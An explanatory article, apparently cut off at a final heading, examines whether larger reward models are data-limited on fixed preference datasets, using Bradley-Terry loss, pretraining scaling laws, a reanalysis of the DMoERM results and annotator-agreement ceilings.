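# Whether Larger Reward Models Are Undertrained on Fixed Preference Datasets

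## How reward models learn from preferences, and what "undertrained" can mean

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people (or another judge standing in for them) tend to prefer. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. People compare tens or hundreds of thousands of answers once, and the reward model can then score as many new answers as the developers like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these scores guide the training of a second language model, called the policy. A simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy produces N answers to one prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score.

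Making a reward model larger often improves it only a little, although language models usually get better with size. The paper that introduced DMoERM, a reward model for Chinese dialogues, reported this for models of 1.8 to 14 billion parameters and suggested that the dataset was too small to train the larger ones fully. If so, a developer with a large reward model should buy more comparisons. Otherwise, the money is better spent on cleaner labels or longer training, or saved by using a smaller model. Too little data, noisy labels, too little training and a needlessly large model can all produce the same small improvement, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

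### From a language model to a score

Developers almost always build a reward model from a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The model's last layer turns its internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method of replacing that layer with a linear layer that maps the final token's representation to one number. The other layers start with their pretrained weights. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still used this method, adding such a layer to Qwen3 base models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then training all the parameters in one pass over the data.

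The data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer. The label carries no information about how much better that answer was, so training needs a rule that connects a difference in scores to the chance of winning. Nearly everyone uses the rule of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

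P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that the rule comes from matching players in games. They ask why it should suit language models, where annotators compare only a few of the possible answers with one another. An answer in a preference dataset may be compared with just one other, whereas a chess player faces many opponents.

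If the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4, the formula turns the difference of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69 that A wins. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the annotator chose A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the annotator chose B. A model that scores both answers equally gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 whichever answer the annotator chose. A new reward model starts with roughly this loss.

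Training lowers the average loss by nudging the scores apart in the direction of the labels. The strength of the nudge is one minus the probability the model gives to the label. In this example, that is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 0.69 if the annotator chose B. Pairs that the model already separates widely in the labeled direction therefore have little further influence, while pairs on which it is confidently wrong have a lot. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten to both has no effect, and a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself.

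Reward models have long been trained for one epoch, which is one full pass over the dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, explains why. Its 6-billion-parameter reward model quickly overfitted when trained for several epochs, fitting the training pairs ever more closely but doing worse on pairs held out for checking. However, *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites several more recent projects that got strong results from two or more epochs, and it reports experiments with one, two and three.

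### Accuracy can stand still while the loss moves

Most papers on reward models report preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the labelled winner. Some call it the consistency rate. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each score difference, whereas the loss also depends on its size. The invented example below follows four held-out pairs through one training run. Each pair's entry is the winner's score minus the loser's.

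| Stage of training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 75% | 0.63 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 75% | 0.39 |
| Late | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | −6.0 | 75% | 1.52 |

Accuracy stays at 75% throughout. Between the early and middle stages, the loss falls by more than a third because the model becomes more confident about the three pairs it ranks correctly. By the late stage, the model is extremely confident about every pair, and the large loss on the one it ranks incorrectly drives up the average.

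Something like this seems to happen in practice. The InstructGPT team saw held-out loss get worse over several epochs, but *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, trained reward models for five epochs and reported that held-out accuracy did not fall much. The datasets and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) give cleaner evidence in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. When they deliberately reversed a share of the training labels, the predicted probabilities moved toward one half well before accuracy fell much.

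A larger model can therefore be better than a smaller one without being more accurate. Whether this improvement matters depends on how the model is used. Best-of-N sampling only requires the right answer to score highest, but training a policy also uses the sizes of the scores.

### Four ways to be held back

Suppose a developer trains a small and a large reward model on the same pairs, and the large one is one point more accurate. The size gain (the improvement from a larger model at a fixed amount of data) is small. This has at least four possible causes, which call for different remedies.

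In the most literal sense, a reward model is undertrained when it is step-limited, meaning that training ends before it has learned what it could from the available pairs. With 20,000 pairs and batches of 64, one epoch is about 313 parameter updates, which may not be enough at a low learning rate. In that case, the training and held-out losses are close together and both still falling when training ends. This kind of undertraining is the easiest to fix. A second epoch helps, and so do extra pairs, if only because each new batch adds an update. A larger model may gain little because its training also ends too early, especially if the developer chose the learning rate for the smaller model.

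A data-limited reward model has too few distinct preference pairs. Its training loss keeps falling while its held-out loss reaches a minimum and then rises. More passes over the data after that minimum make the model worse, while more pairs improve it. Adding parameters helps little or makes the model worse.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show the mechanism with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first answer with the second a thousand times, and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the better answer wins that single comparison with probability 0.73. Nothing else in the data contradicts the result, so moving the scores of the first and third answers further apart always lowers the training loss. Minimising the loss fully drives the gap to infinity, in the wrong direction about one time in four. They also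 trained language models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters as reward models, on labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and overfitting set in after one or two epochs. This is good evidence that reward models can run out of useful preference data, but it does not establish that larger models run out sooner, as the DMoERM explanation requires.

A reward model can also be size-limited, meaning that it has too few parameters. The two losses then level off close together, and neither more passes nor more pairs shift them, but a sufficiently larger model reaches a lower loss. The gain from a larger model can still be small, because the return on parameters can be slow or come late. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the parameters in pretraining cut the loss by only about 5%. Wang and colleagues found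 that on some tests of objective knowledge only their larger reward models improved steadily with more pairs, so two models that are both too small for a task may perform similarly. The gain can also be small on an easy task, where the small model may already have all the capacity it needs and size hardly matters whatever the amount of data.

The last obstacle is label noise, which arises because people disagree about answers and make mistakes. A label-limited model's held-out loss levels off early, at about the same value whatever the model's size. Further passes can still lower the training loss because the model starts to fit individual erroneous labels, but the held-out loss then rises, as it does when data are scarce. Extra pairs of the same quality can average out some of the noise in training. More careful annotation can also raise the label ceiling, the highest accuracy any model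 could reach given the noise in the test labels, which extra pairs of the same quality and extra parameters cannot do.

These conditions can occur together. A preference dataset can easily be both small and noisy, and noise increases the number of pairs a model needs.

### Two sizes, two datasets

Results from a single dataset cannot show which cause is responsible. Telling the causes apart takes at least four training runs, with two model sizes each trained on two amounts of data. These runs let us estimate the size-data interaction, which is the change in the gain from a larger model as the data grow. If the larger model had too few preference pairs, adding more should help it more than the smaller one, and the interaction should be positive. The accuracies below are invented.

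| What holds the models back | 1B, 20,000 pairs | 10B, 20,000 pairs | 1B, 80,000 pairs | 10B, 80,000 pairs | Size gain, small then large dataset | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few pairs, above all for the larger model | 66% | 67% | 68% | 73% | 1, then 5 points | +4 |
| Too few pairs, for both sizes alike | 66% | 67% | 70% | 71% | 1, then 1 point | 0 |
| Too few parameters, or noisy labels | 66% | 67% | 66% | 67% | 1, then 1 point | 0 |
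| Too few updates, with one pass over each dataset | 66% | 67% | 68% | 73% | 1, then 5 points | +4 |

All the rows are the same at 20,000 pairs. Readers of scaling studies are most likely to misjudge the second row. There, more data helps both model sizes by four points, so the larger model was no more short of data than the smaller one. A data gain (the improvement from more data at a fixed model size) therefore does not prove the DMoERM explanation.

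The first and last rows agree in every cell because, under one-pass training, four times the pairs also means four times the updates. To separate a shortage of pairs from a shortage of updates, a developer has to compare four passes over the 20,000 pairs with one pass over 80,000. If the 10-billion-parameter model reaches 73% both ways, too few updates were the problem. However, the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset, so repetition stops helping sooner on smaller datasets. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) derives this result for linear regression and supports it with experiments on language models.

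The interaction is also hard to measure. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The interaction combines four such accuracies, so its standard error would be about 2.9 points if their errors were independent. Scoring all four models on the same test pairs reduces this, but an interaction of one or two points on a small test set is still weak evidence. Accuracy also has little room to rise near the label ceiling, so an interaction that is clear in the loss may not show up in accuracy.

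### Two formulas from pretraining

Researchers who study pretraining have tried to capture the joint effect of model size and data in a single equation. Two of these equations are standard references. Both predict the loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D, but they imply opposite answers about how N and D interact. Later work has corrected both equations, but comparing them is still the clearest way to state the question.

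Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and stopped each run when the test loss ceased to fall. With their fitted constants the formula is

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^0.74 + D₀/D]^0.103, where N₀ = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D₀ = 1.8 × 10¹³.

The two shortages are terms in the same bracket, and the larger one dominates. Raising the parameters from 100 million to 1 billion lowers the predicted loss by 0.03 with 100 million tokens and by 0.37, twelve times as much, with 10 billion. This is a mathematical form of the DMoERM explanation that a bigger model gains almost nothing from its size when there is little data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that an eightfold increase in parameters requires about five times the data to keep overfitting from cancelling the benefit.

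Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted more than 400 models with a sum instead:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. (For preference pairs, the counterpart is disagreement among judges. If people split three to one on every pair, no model can get its average loss below 0.56.) The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last is the loss added by finite training data. Because N and D never appear in the same term, the formula assumes no interaction between model size and data. The data term cancels when one subtracts the loss of a large model from that of a small one, so going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.42 at any D.

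So a large gain from more data is compatible with either formula, and they differ only in how model size and data interact. But the two teams defined D differently. Kaplan and colleagues used it for the size of a dataset that a run could pass over repeatedly. Hoffmann and colleagues used it for the number of tokens processed, each used about once, and described the last term of their formula as the loss added by stopping after finitely many steps on a finite sample. That term therefore combines the effects of too few updates and too little data, and one-pass training of reward models confounds them in the same way.

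Later work has challenged parts of both. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned the earlier paper's best-known advice, to spend most of any extra computing power on size. They traced the error to a learning-rate schedule of fixed length, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data behind the additive formula and disputed the confidence intervals around its constants.

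The most relevant revisions concern repeated data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and found that larger ones overfit faster. They keep the sum and add a penalty whose simplest version is proportional to the number of repeat passes times N, divided by the number of unique tokens. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) separately count unique examples and total examples processed, so they have distinct terms for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. These terms correspond closely to the size-limited, step-limited and data-limited cases above.

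Both revisions restore the positive interaction, but they differ for single-epoch training, which is how developers train most reward models. Lovelace and colleagues' penalty is zero when no examples are repeated, so the interaction disappears too. In Bryant and Liu's formula, the overfitting term depends on the number of parameters and unique examples regardless of training length, so a large model trained on a small dataset is penalized for its size even in one pass. Neither team tested its formula on reward models, and theory alone is not enough to determine which formula fits them better.

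### Why "undertrained" does not carry over

Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the word "undertrained" by applying it to the large language models of their day. Gopher, one of those models, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same amount of compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than Gopher on nearly every test. This result led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers now deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter to get small models that are cheap to run.

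The rule does not carry over to reward models, because their parameters have already been fitted to a vast amount of text, and preference training only has to turn what is there into a score. For example, a dataset of 20,000 pairs, with two answers per pair and 500 tokens per answer, contains 20 million tokens. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that is 0.002 tokens per parameter, ten thousand times fewer than the rule requires, yet reward models trained on datasets of about that size work.

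The rule helps a pretraining team divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training tokens. Calling Gopher undertrained means that the same computing power would have been better used on a smaller model trained on more tokens. It doesn't mean that Gopher's extra parameters were useless, and in the additive formula they reduce the loss by the same amount at 300 billion tokens as at any other number. A reward model developer usually has a fixed number of preference pairs and computing power to spare, and wants to know whether a larger model can make use of the pairs at all.

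Tokens are a poor measure of how much preference data there is. In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token, but a preference pair of a thousand tokens supplies only one yes-or-no label. Twenty thousand pairs therefore carry at most 20,000 bits of information about what people prefer, however long the answers are.

Pretraining results give some reason to expect the opposite of the DMoERM explanation. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models reached a given loss with fewer examples than small ones. If that advantage carries over to preference training, a larger reward model might need fewer pairs because it starts with better representations of the answers. But it also has more capacity to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. Experiments on reward models are needed to determine which effect is larger.

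## The original claim: models of 1.8 to 14 billion parameters on 21,680 Chinese dialogues

The suggestion that larger reward models lack data comes from one sentence in an appendix to *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024). Quan set out to improve reward models by dividing the work among specialists, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) cites the paper for that design. Quan trained larger versions to see whether the design benefited from size, and wrote the sentence to explain why they were only slightly better. The same appendix describes a test of all three model sizes on a sixth of the data. Quan ran it to answer a question about annotation costs, but it can also be used to check the explanation because it allows a comparison of several model sizes on two amounts of data.

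### The dialogues and their labels

The dataset has 21,680 dialogues, over 98% of them in Chinese. They range from 1 to 27 turns, with an average of 3.7, and each ends with a user's message and several candidate answers to it. Text creation is the largest category (6,498 dialogues), followed by roleplay (4,150), objective knowledge questions (3,595), subjective knowledge questions (3,413) and chitchat (3,315). The other 709 cover tasks like mathematics, code and translation.

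Annotators ranked the candidate answers. A ranking of four answers gives six preference pairs, so the dataset has more pairs than dialogues. But the six pairs from one ranking share a prompt and the same four answers, so a model learns less from them than from six pairs on different prompts.

Two annotators judged each item and then settled the final ranking by discussion. On average, pairs of annotators agreed 74% of the time. Quan uses "consistency rate" both for this agreement and for a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs.

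Quan theorizes that people disagree because one answer is often better in some respects and worse in others. To check this, Quan split 200 pairs of text-creation answers into two groups. Annotators ranked the first group directly. In the second group, they judged each answer on five qualities, such as readability and logic, before giving an overall preference. This raised their overall agreement by five percentage points and slowed them down by only about 10%.

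### One score from several specialists

DMoERM applies the same idea to the reward model. A small router sorts each dialogue into one of five tasks and passes it to the reward model for that task. Inside that model, five or six experts each evaluate one quality, such as empathy or richness of content for roleplay. The experts share one language model, Alibaba's Qwen-1.8B-Chat in the main experiments, and each adds its own small set of trainable weights using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A small network combines the experts' outputs into a single score.

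Training had three phases. In Phase 1, Quan trained all the parameters of the language model on 60% of the human rankings for the task, which produced an ordinary reward model. In Phase 2, Quan trained the experts on labels from Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, which compared pairs of answers on one quality at a time. Quan submitted each pair twice, once in each order, and kept only the pairs on which Ernie Bot chose the same answer both times. In Phase 3, Quan froze the language model and the experts, and trained only the combining network on the remaining 40% of the human rankings.

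On roleplay, the 1.8-billion-parameter model reached 56% accuracy in Phase 1 and 68% in Phase 3. Between those phases, the experts matched 80 to 86% of Ernie Bot's held-out labels, although the filtering had made those labels easier to predict. So apart from the small weights that Quan added, the underlying language model already had enough capacity for 68%, but the human rankings in Phase 1 were not enough to train it to that level. This suggests that even the smallest model was limited by too little information in the data rather than too few parameters.

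### A small gain and two explanations

Quan repeated the experiment with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The table gives accuracy over all categories for DMoERM and three alternatives: a single reward model, the average of five reward models that differ only in their random seeds, and DMoERM without the router.

| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B | 14B | Gain from 1.8B to 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
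| Single | 58.2% | 59.2% | 60.5% | 2.3 points |
| Average of five | 62.4% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 2.5 points |
| DMoERM without router | 67.0% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 2.6 points |
| DMoERM | 70.7% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 2.5 points |

Quan reports that DMoERM improved accuracy by about 1.9% for the 7B model and 3.6% for the 14B model. These are relative gains, equivalent to 1.4 and 2.5 percentage points.

Going from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters is just under three doublings, so DMoERM gained about 0.84 points per doubling and the single reward model about 0.78. Both gained more per doubling between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 1.8 and 7 billion. The single model's gain rose from 0.5 to 1.3 points, and DMoERM's rose from 0.7 to 1.1. If a fixed dataset increasingly limited larger models, we would expect these gains to shrink. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but all four rows of the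 table show the same pattern.

Quan gives two reasons for the small gain. The first is label noise. Annotators agreed only 74% of the time, and Quan finds it "challenging to further improve when consistency rates near the 70% mark". The second, which is the claim at issue here, is that "the larger models may not have been sufficiently trained" because the amount of training data was fixed. Quan says this "may also be a factor".

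That is a cautious suggestion, and Quan did not test it. It is also ambiguous, because the wording fits data-limited and step-limited models alike.

The results in the table are a problem for the noise explanation. Single reward models scored between 58 and 61%, well short of the 70% mark, yet they gained as little from size as DMoERM did. Something therefore kept the gain small long before accuracy approached annotator agreement.

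Averaging five models added 4.2 points at 1.8 billion parameters and 4.4 points at both larger sizes. Models that overfit pick up chance patterns that partly differ between random seeds, so averaging should help most where overfitting is worst. The similar gains suggest that the larger models overfitted hardly more than the small one. This evidence is indirect, because all five models saw the same data and averaging cannot remove the errors they shared.

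### The same models on a sixth of the data

DMoERM needs more labels than the other methods. In the version without the router, each item needs six annotations instead of one, because annotators judge five qualities as well as the overall preference. To compare the methods using the same number of annotations, Quan trained this version on a random sixth of the data and the other methods on all of it. Quan also recorded its accuracy at the end of Phase 1, when it was still an ordinary reward model. Together with the full-data results, these results allow two comparisons at each of three model sizes.

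| Reward model | Data | 1.8B | 7B | 14B | Gain from 1.8B to 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single (end of Phase 1) | One sixth | 54.8% | 55.9% | 57.2% | 2.4 points |
| Single | All | 58.2% | 59.2% | 60.5% | 2.3 points |
| DMoERM without router | One sixth | 64.1% | 65.3% | 66.5% | 2.4 points |
| DMoERM without router | All | 67.0% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 2.6 points |

If the larger models were especially short of data, removing most of it should have hurt them most. With the single reward model, the 1.8B version lost 3.4 points and the 7B and 14B versions lost 3.3 points each, so the size-data interaction is −0.1 points, which is effectively zero. With DMoERM without the router, the three sizes lost 2.9, 3.1 and 3.1 points, an interaction of +0.2.

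More data clearly helped, so label noise had not stopped the models from learning more. But the benefit did not depend on model size, which fits a dataset that was too small for all the models, not just the larger ones.

The sixfold increase in data is about 2.6 doublings, so the single reward model gained roughly 1.3 points per doubling of the data, slightly more than the 0.8 points it gained per doubling of the parameters. A developer could reasonably conclude that more comparisons are worth collecting, but they would help the 1.8B model as much as a larger one.

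The estimate of 1.3 points per doubling is probably too high, because Phase 1 uses only 60% of its sample. The model in the first row therefore trained on about a tenth of the data, or at most 2,200 dialogues. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the gain falls to 1.0 point per doubling. The 60% applies at every model size, so it should not create or hide an interaction. DMoERM without the router, which gained about 1.2 points per doubling, does not have this problem because Quan divided the data between phases in the same way in both runs.

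The lack of error bars is more serious. With a test set of 2,000 pairs, for example, the interaction would have a standard error of 2.2 points if the four errors were independent. The near-identical losses at three sizes suggest that much of the error cancelled, but these results cannot rule out a true interaction of about one point.

Another of Quan's experiments is a reason not to rely on small differences in accuracy. Training on roleplay alone gave 56.7% accuracy on roleplay. Adding the chitchat and text-creation data lowered it to 52.0%, and accuracy on the other two categories fell in the same way. This suggests that adding data from a different task can reduce accuracy. Yet the single 1.8B model trained on every category scored 58.2% overall, almost the same as the average of the models trained on one category each (58.3%, weighting categories by size). The two results are hard to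 reconcile. One of them may be off by several points, or mixing may hurt only some combinations of tasks.

Quan's comparison also stops at 21,680 dialogues. Model size and dataset size could still interact with ten times as many, if the larger models have abilities that only a much bigger dataset brings out.

### Whether training stopped too soon

"Not sufficiently trained" could also mean that the larger models needed more updates. Quan used early stopping rather than a fixed number of passes over the data. Each update used one example, and Quan measured validation accuracy every 100 updates. Training ended after 20 measurements in a row without improvement, and Quan kept the best version. A model with little data could therefore go over the same examples repeatedly for as long as that helped.

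So the gain from more data in the table is unlikely to come only from extra updates, as it could if each run had made a single pass over its data. The smallest run stopped after 2,000 updates without improvement, which was nearly a full pass over its sample.

Quan's training curves for roleplay also suggest that the 1.8B model had enough updates. In Phase 1, accuracy climbed quickly on the training pairs but rose slowly on the test pairs and levelled off at 56%. A model that needed more updates would still be improving on both. The gap between training and test accuracy suggests too few examples, although noisy labels can also cause it.

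Other teams have seen the same thing with more data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tracked a reward model's accuracy on Anthropic's public preference dataset. Training and validation accuracy rose together in the first epoch. In later epochs only training accuracy kept rising, and test accuracy stalled or fell. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model of the same name, reports that the developers' reward models memorized the data so heavily that performance collapsed in a second epoch. The developers therefore made a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs before moving on to about 350,000 higher-quality ones.

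Stopping early helps because it keeps rarely compared answers close to their starting scores. Zhu and colleagues show this for a simple case in their work on Iterative Data Smoothing. After one update from equal scores, the gap between two answers' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). In their example of three answers, suppose the best one wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses its only comparison with the third. Its net wins are 461, against 1 for the third answer, so it still scores far higher after one update. Full training would put the third answer on top.

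The curves are for the 1.8B model only, so they don't settle whether the 7B and 14B models were undertrained. Quan also lowered the learning rate as size increased. In Phase 1 it was 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the 1.8B model, 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the 7B model and 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the 14B model. Lower rates for larger models are common practice, but the stopping rule gave the 14B model the same 2,000 updates to show an improvement as the 1.8B model. Quan used the Adam optimizer, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so in those 2,000 updates the 14B model could move its weights less than a third as far as the 1.8B model could.

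On the full dataset, 2,000 updates cover only about a tenth of the dialogues. A 14B model that was learning slowly could have reached a plateau and stopped before it had seen most of them. It would then have been literally undertrained and unable to make full use of the extra data. This would push the measured interaction toward zero and hide a real one. This possibility is the strongest objection to treating the comparison with a sixth of the data as evidence against Quan's explanation.

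The objection is easy to test because Quan released the dataset and the code. Anyone with the hardware could retrain the 14B model at several learning rates and wait longer before stopping. If its accuracy rose by several points on the full data, and by less on a sixth of it, that would support Quan's suggestion.

### How high accuracy could go

Quan's noise explanation assumes that 74% agreement between annotators makes progress difficult from about 70% accuracy onward. But a model can match people's labels more often than people match one another, and a short calculation gives the actual limit.

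Take one preference pair, and let p be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers answer A. Two annotators agree if both choose A or both choose B, so they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

A reward model always prefers the same response in a given pair, so it agrees with annotators most often when it prefers the majority's choice. If a fraction p of annotators prefer one of the two responses, such a model matches a random annotator's label with probability max(p, 1 − p). When annotators split 80 to 20, the model matches 80% of labels, but two random annotators agree only 68% of the time because each sometimes takes the minority view.

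Over a whole dataset, agreement is the average of p² + (1 − p)² and the label ceiling is the average of max(p, 1 − p). Agreement alone does not determine the ceiling, which also depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Two extreme cases give the lowest and highest ceilings possible at 74% agreement.

| How annotators split | Agreement | Label ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 48% of pairs, evenly split on the rest | 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 74% | 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 74% |
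| 84.6 to 15.4 on every pair | 0.846² + 0.154² = 74% | 84.6% |

The ceiling cannot be lower than in the first row. Write m for the larger of p and 1 − p. Then m exceeds the chance of agreement by (2m − 1)(1 − m), which is never negative and is zero only for an even split or a unanimous one. It cannot be higher than in the second row either. The chance of agreement is a convex function of m, so for a given average m, agreement is lowest when m is the same for every pair. Setting m² + (1 − m)² = 0.74 gives

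m = (1 + √(2 × 0.74 − 1)) / 2 = 0.846.

So the best possible accuracy against a single annotator's label is between 74% and about 84.6%, assuming Quan counted agreement pair by pair and annotators judge independently.

The upper limit restates an old result about nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label a new case by copying the label of the most similar known one. With unlimited data, this amounts to asking a second annotator about the same case, so the classifier's error rate equals the rate at which annotators disagree. Cover and Hart showed that this rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error any classifier can achieve. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) proved it without their restrictions on the data. With 26% disagreement, R must be at least 15.4%. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning by language models, uses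 a formula that reduces to the one above when there are two possible answers. This formula assumes that annotators are equally error-prone on every item, so it always gives the upper limit.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They had two simulated annotators label cases at random, with probabilities that depended on a single variable, and trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of these labels. The annotators matched each other with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.58, while the classifier matched them with a score of 0.67. The classifier lost this advantage in some of their other simulations, where it lacked information that the annotators used.

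Quan's introduction equates 60 to 75% agreement with at least 25% label noise. By the same reasoning, 26% disagreement means between 15.4 and 26% of single-annotator labels go against the majority view, so 25% is near the top of that range.

However, the test labels in Quan's dataset come from two annotators who talked through their differences, which can raise the ceiling further. If every pair splits 84.6 to 15.4, two annotators will both pick the popular answer 71.6% of the time, both pick the other one 2.4% of the time, and disagree on 26% of pairs. If they settled disagreements by tossing a coin, the final label would favor the popular answer 84.6% of the time, the same as a single annotator's. If discussion always led them to the popular answer, the figure would be 97.6%. The true figure is presumably between these two, since discussion catches careless mistakes but may also let the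 more stubborn annotator win.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, also distinguish between matching people's combined labels and being right. They assume that a right answer exists, even if nobody can observe it, and that annotators tend to get the same items right. Under these assumptions, two equally accurate annotators who agree 74% of the time can each be right at most 86% of the time. With a further assumption about how models and annotators err, they prove that a model's accuracy on combined labels understates how often it is right. The assumption that a right answer exists fits Quan's questions about objective knowledge better than chitchat, where there may be no right answer beyond what most people like.

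Quan's own results show no barrier at 74%. The 14B version of DMoERM reached 74.7% on text creation, 76.7% on objective knowledge questions and 77.0% on subjective ones. The 74% is an average over the whole dataset, and annotators may have agreed more often in these categories, so the model did not necessarily exceed their agreement rate. But a ceiling should at least slow improvement as accuracy nears it, and going from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters helped about as much on subjective knowledge questions, where accuracy was highest (74.2 to 77.0%, a gain of 2.8 points), as on chitchat (66.4 to 69.1%, a gain of 2.7 points).

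Single reward models are even further from the ceiling. The 14B model scored 60.5%, at least 13.5 points below it. Data on graphic design show a similar gap. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare AI-generated images, with 80 prompts for each criterion. A small network they trained on the comparisons reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with what they call a single-rater ceiling of 74.1%.

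Noise in the training labels, unlike noise in the test labels, can slow learning at any level of accuracy. That would help explain why Quan's models did so much better with more data. But extra data helped models of every size about equally, so if noise was the reason, it held back the 1.8B model about as much as the 14B one.

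## Measurements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, 2020 to 2023

Quan compared two amounts of data, the larger being 21,680 dialogues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already tested reward models over much wider ranges of size and data while building some of the first assistants trained with RLHF. They wanted to know whether to spend money on more comparisons or on larger models, and they mostly reported the average accuracy gained per doubling of the data and per doubling of the parameters. These averages cannot show whether larger models were more limited by data than smaller ones, though some of the curves behind them come closer to showing it.

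### Opposite answers from OpenAI

OpenAI published the earliest of these measurements in 2020, as part of a project on summarizing Reddit posts. Annotators compared two summaries of the same post, and the team trained reward models on their choices. The team trained seven versions, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8 points.

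Reward models for summaries therefore gained more from added parameters than from added comparisons. Going from 160 million to 13 billion parameters takes 6.3 doublings, which add about 11 points at the average rate per doubling. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings, which add about 3 points. The gains from size were large even though the dataset was only a few times larger than Quan's.

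A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) found the reverse. Doubling the number of comparisons raised reward model accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by only about 0.4%, although the trend with size was noisier. Both figures are presumably percentage points. WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with quotations from the pages it found. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators compared pairs of answers with their references, and the team trained its final reward models on about 16,000 of the 21,500 comparisons. The models had 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

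At that rate, going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters, a factor of 230, adds about 3 points. The same averages imply that slightly more than tripling the number of comparisons would add as much at any model size. Each comparison took an annotator about ten minutes, so doubling the 16,000 comparisons would have taken about 2,700 more hours of work.

WebGPT's small gain from size looks much like Quan's, and too few updates are unlikely to explain it. Nakano and colleagues allowed each reward model up to six epochs, chose the stopping point by validation accuracy, and stopped after one epoch at all three sizes. If the 175-billion-parameter model had merely needed more updates, a second pass over the same comparisons should have helped it. Poor tuning is also an unlikely explanation. The largest model's learning rate was 12.5 times lower than the smallest's, but the team put less effort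 into tuning the two smaller models, which should have exaggerated the gain from size if it had any effect.

More comparisons improved these models and more passes over the same data did not, which is how data-limited models behave. But training stopped after one epoch for the smallest model as well as the largest. The team varied both the number of parameters and the share of the comparisons used, so its runs could have shown whether the effect of more data depended on model size. However, it summarized the runs with one slope for data and one for size, which are equally consistent with a dataset that was too small for every model and one that was too small for only the largest.

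### A formula with no room for an interaction

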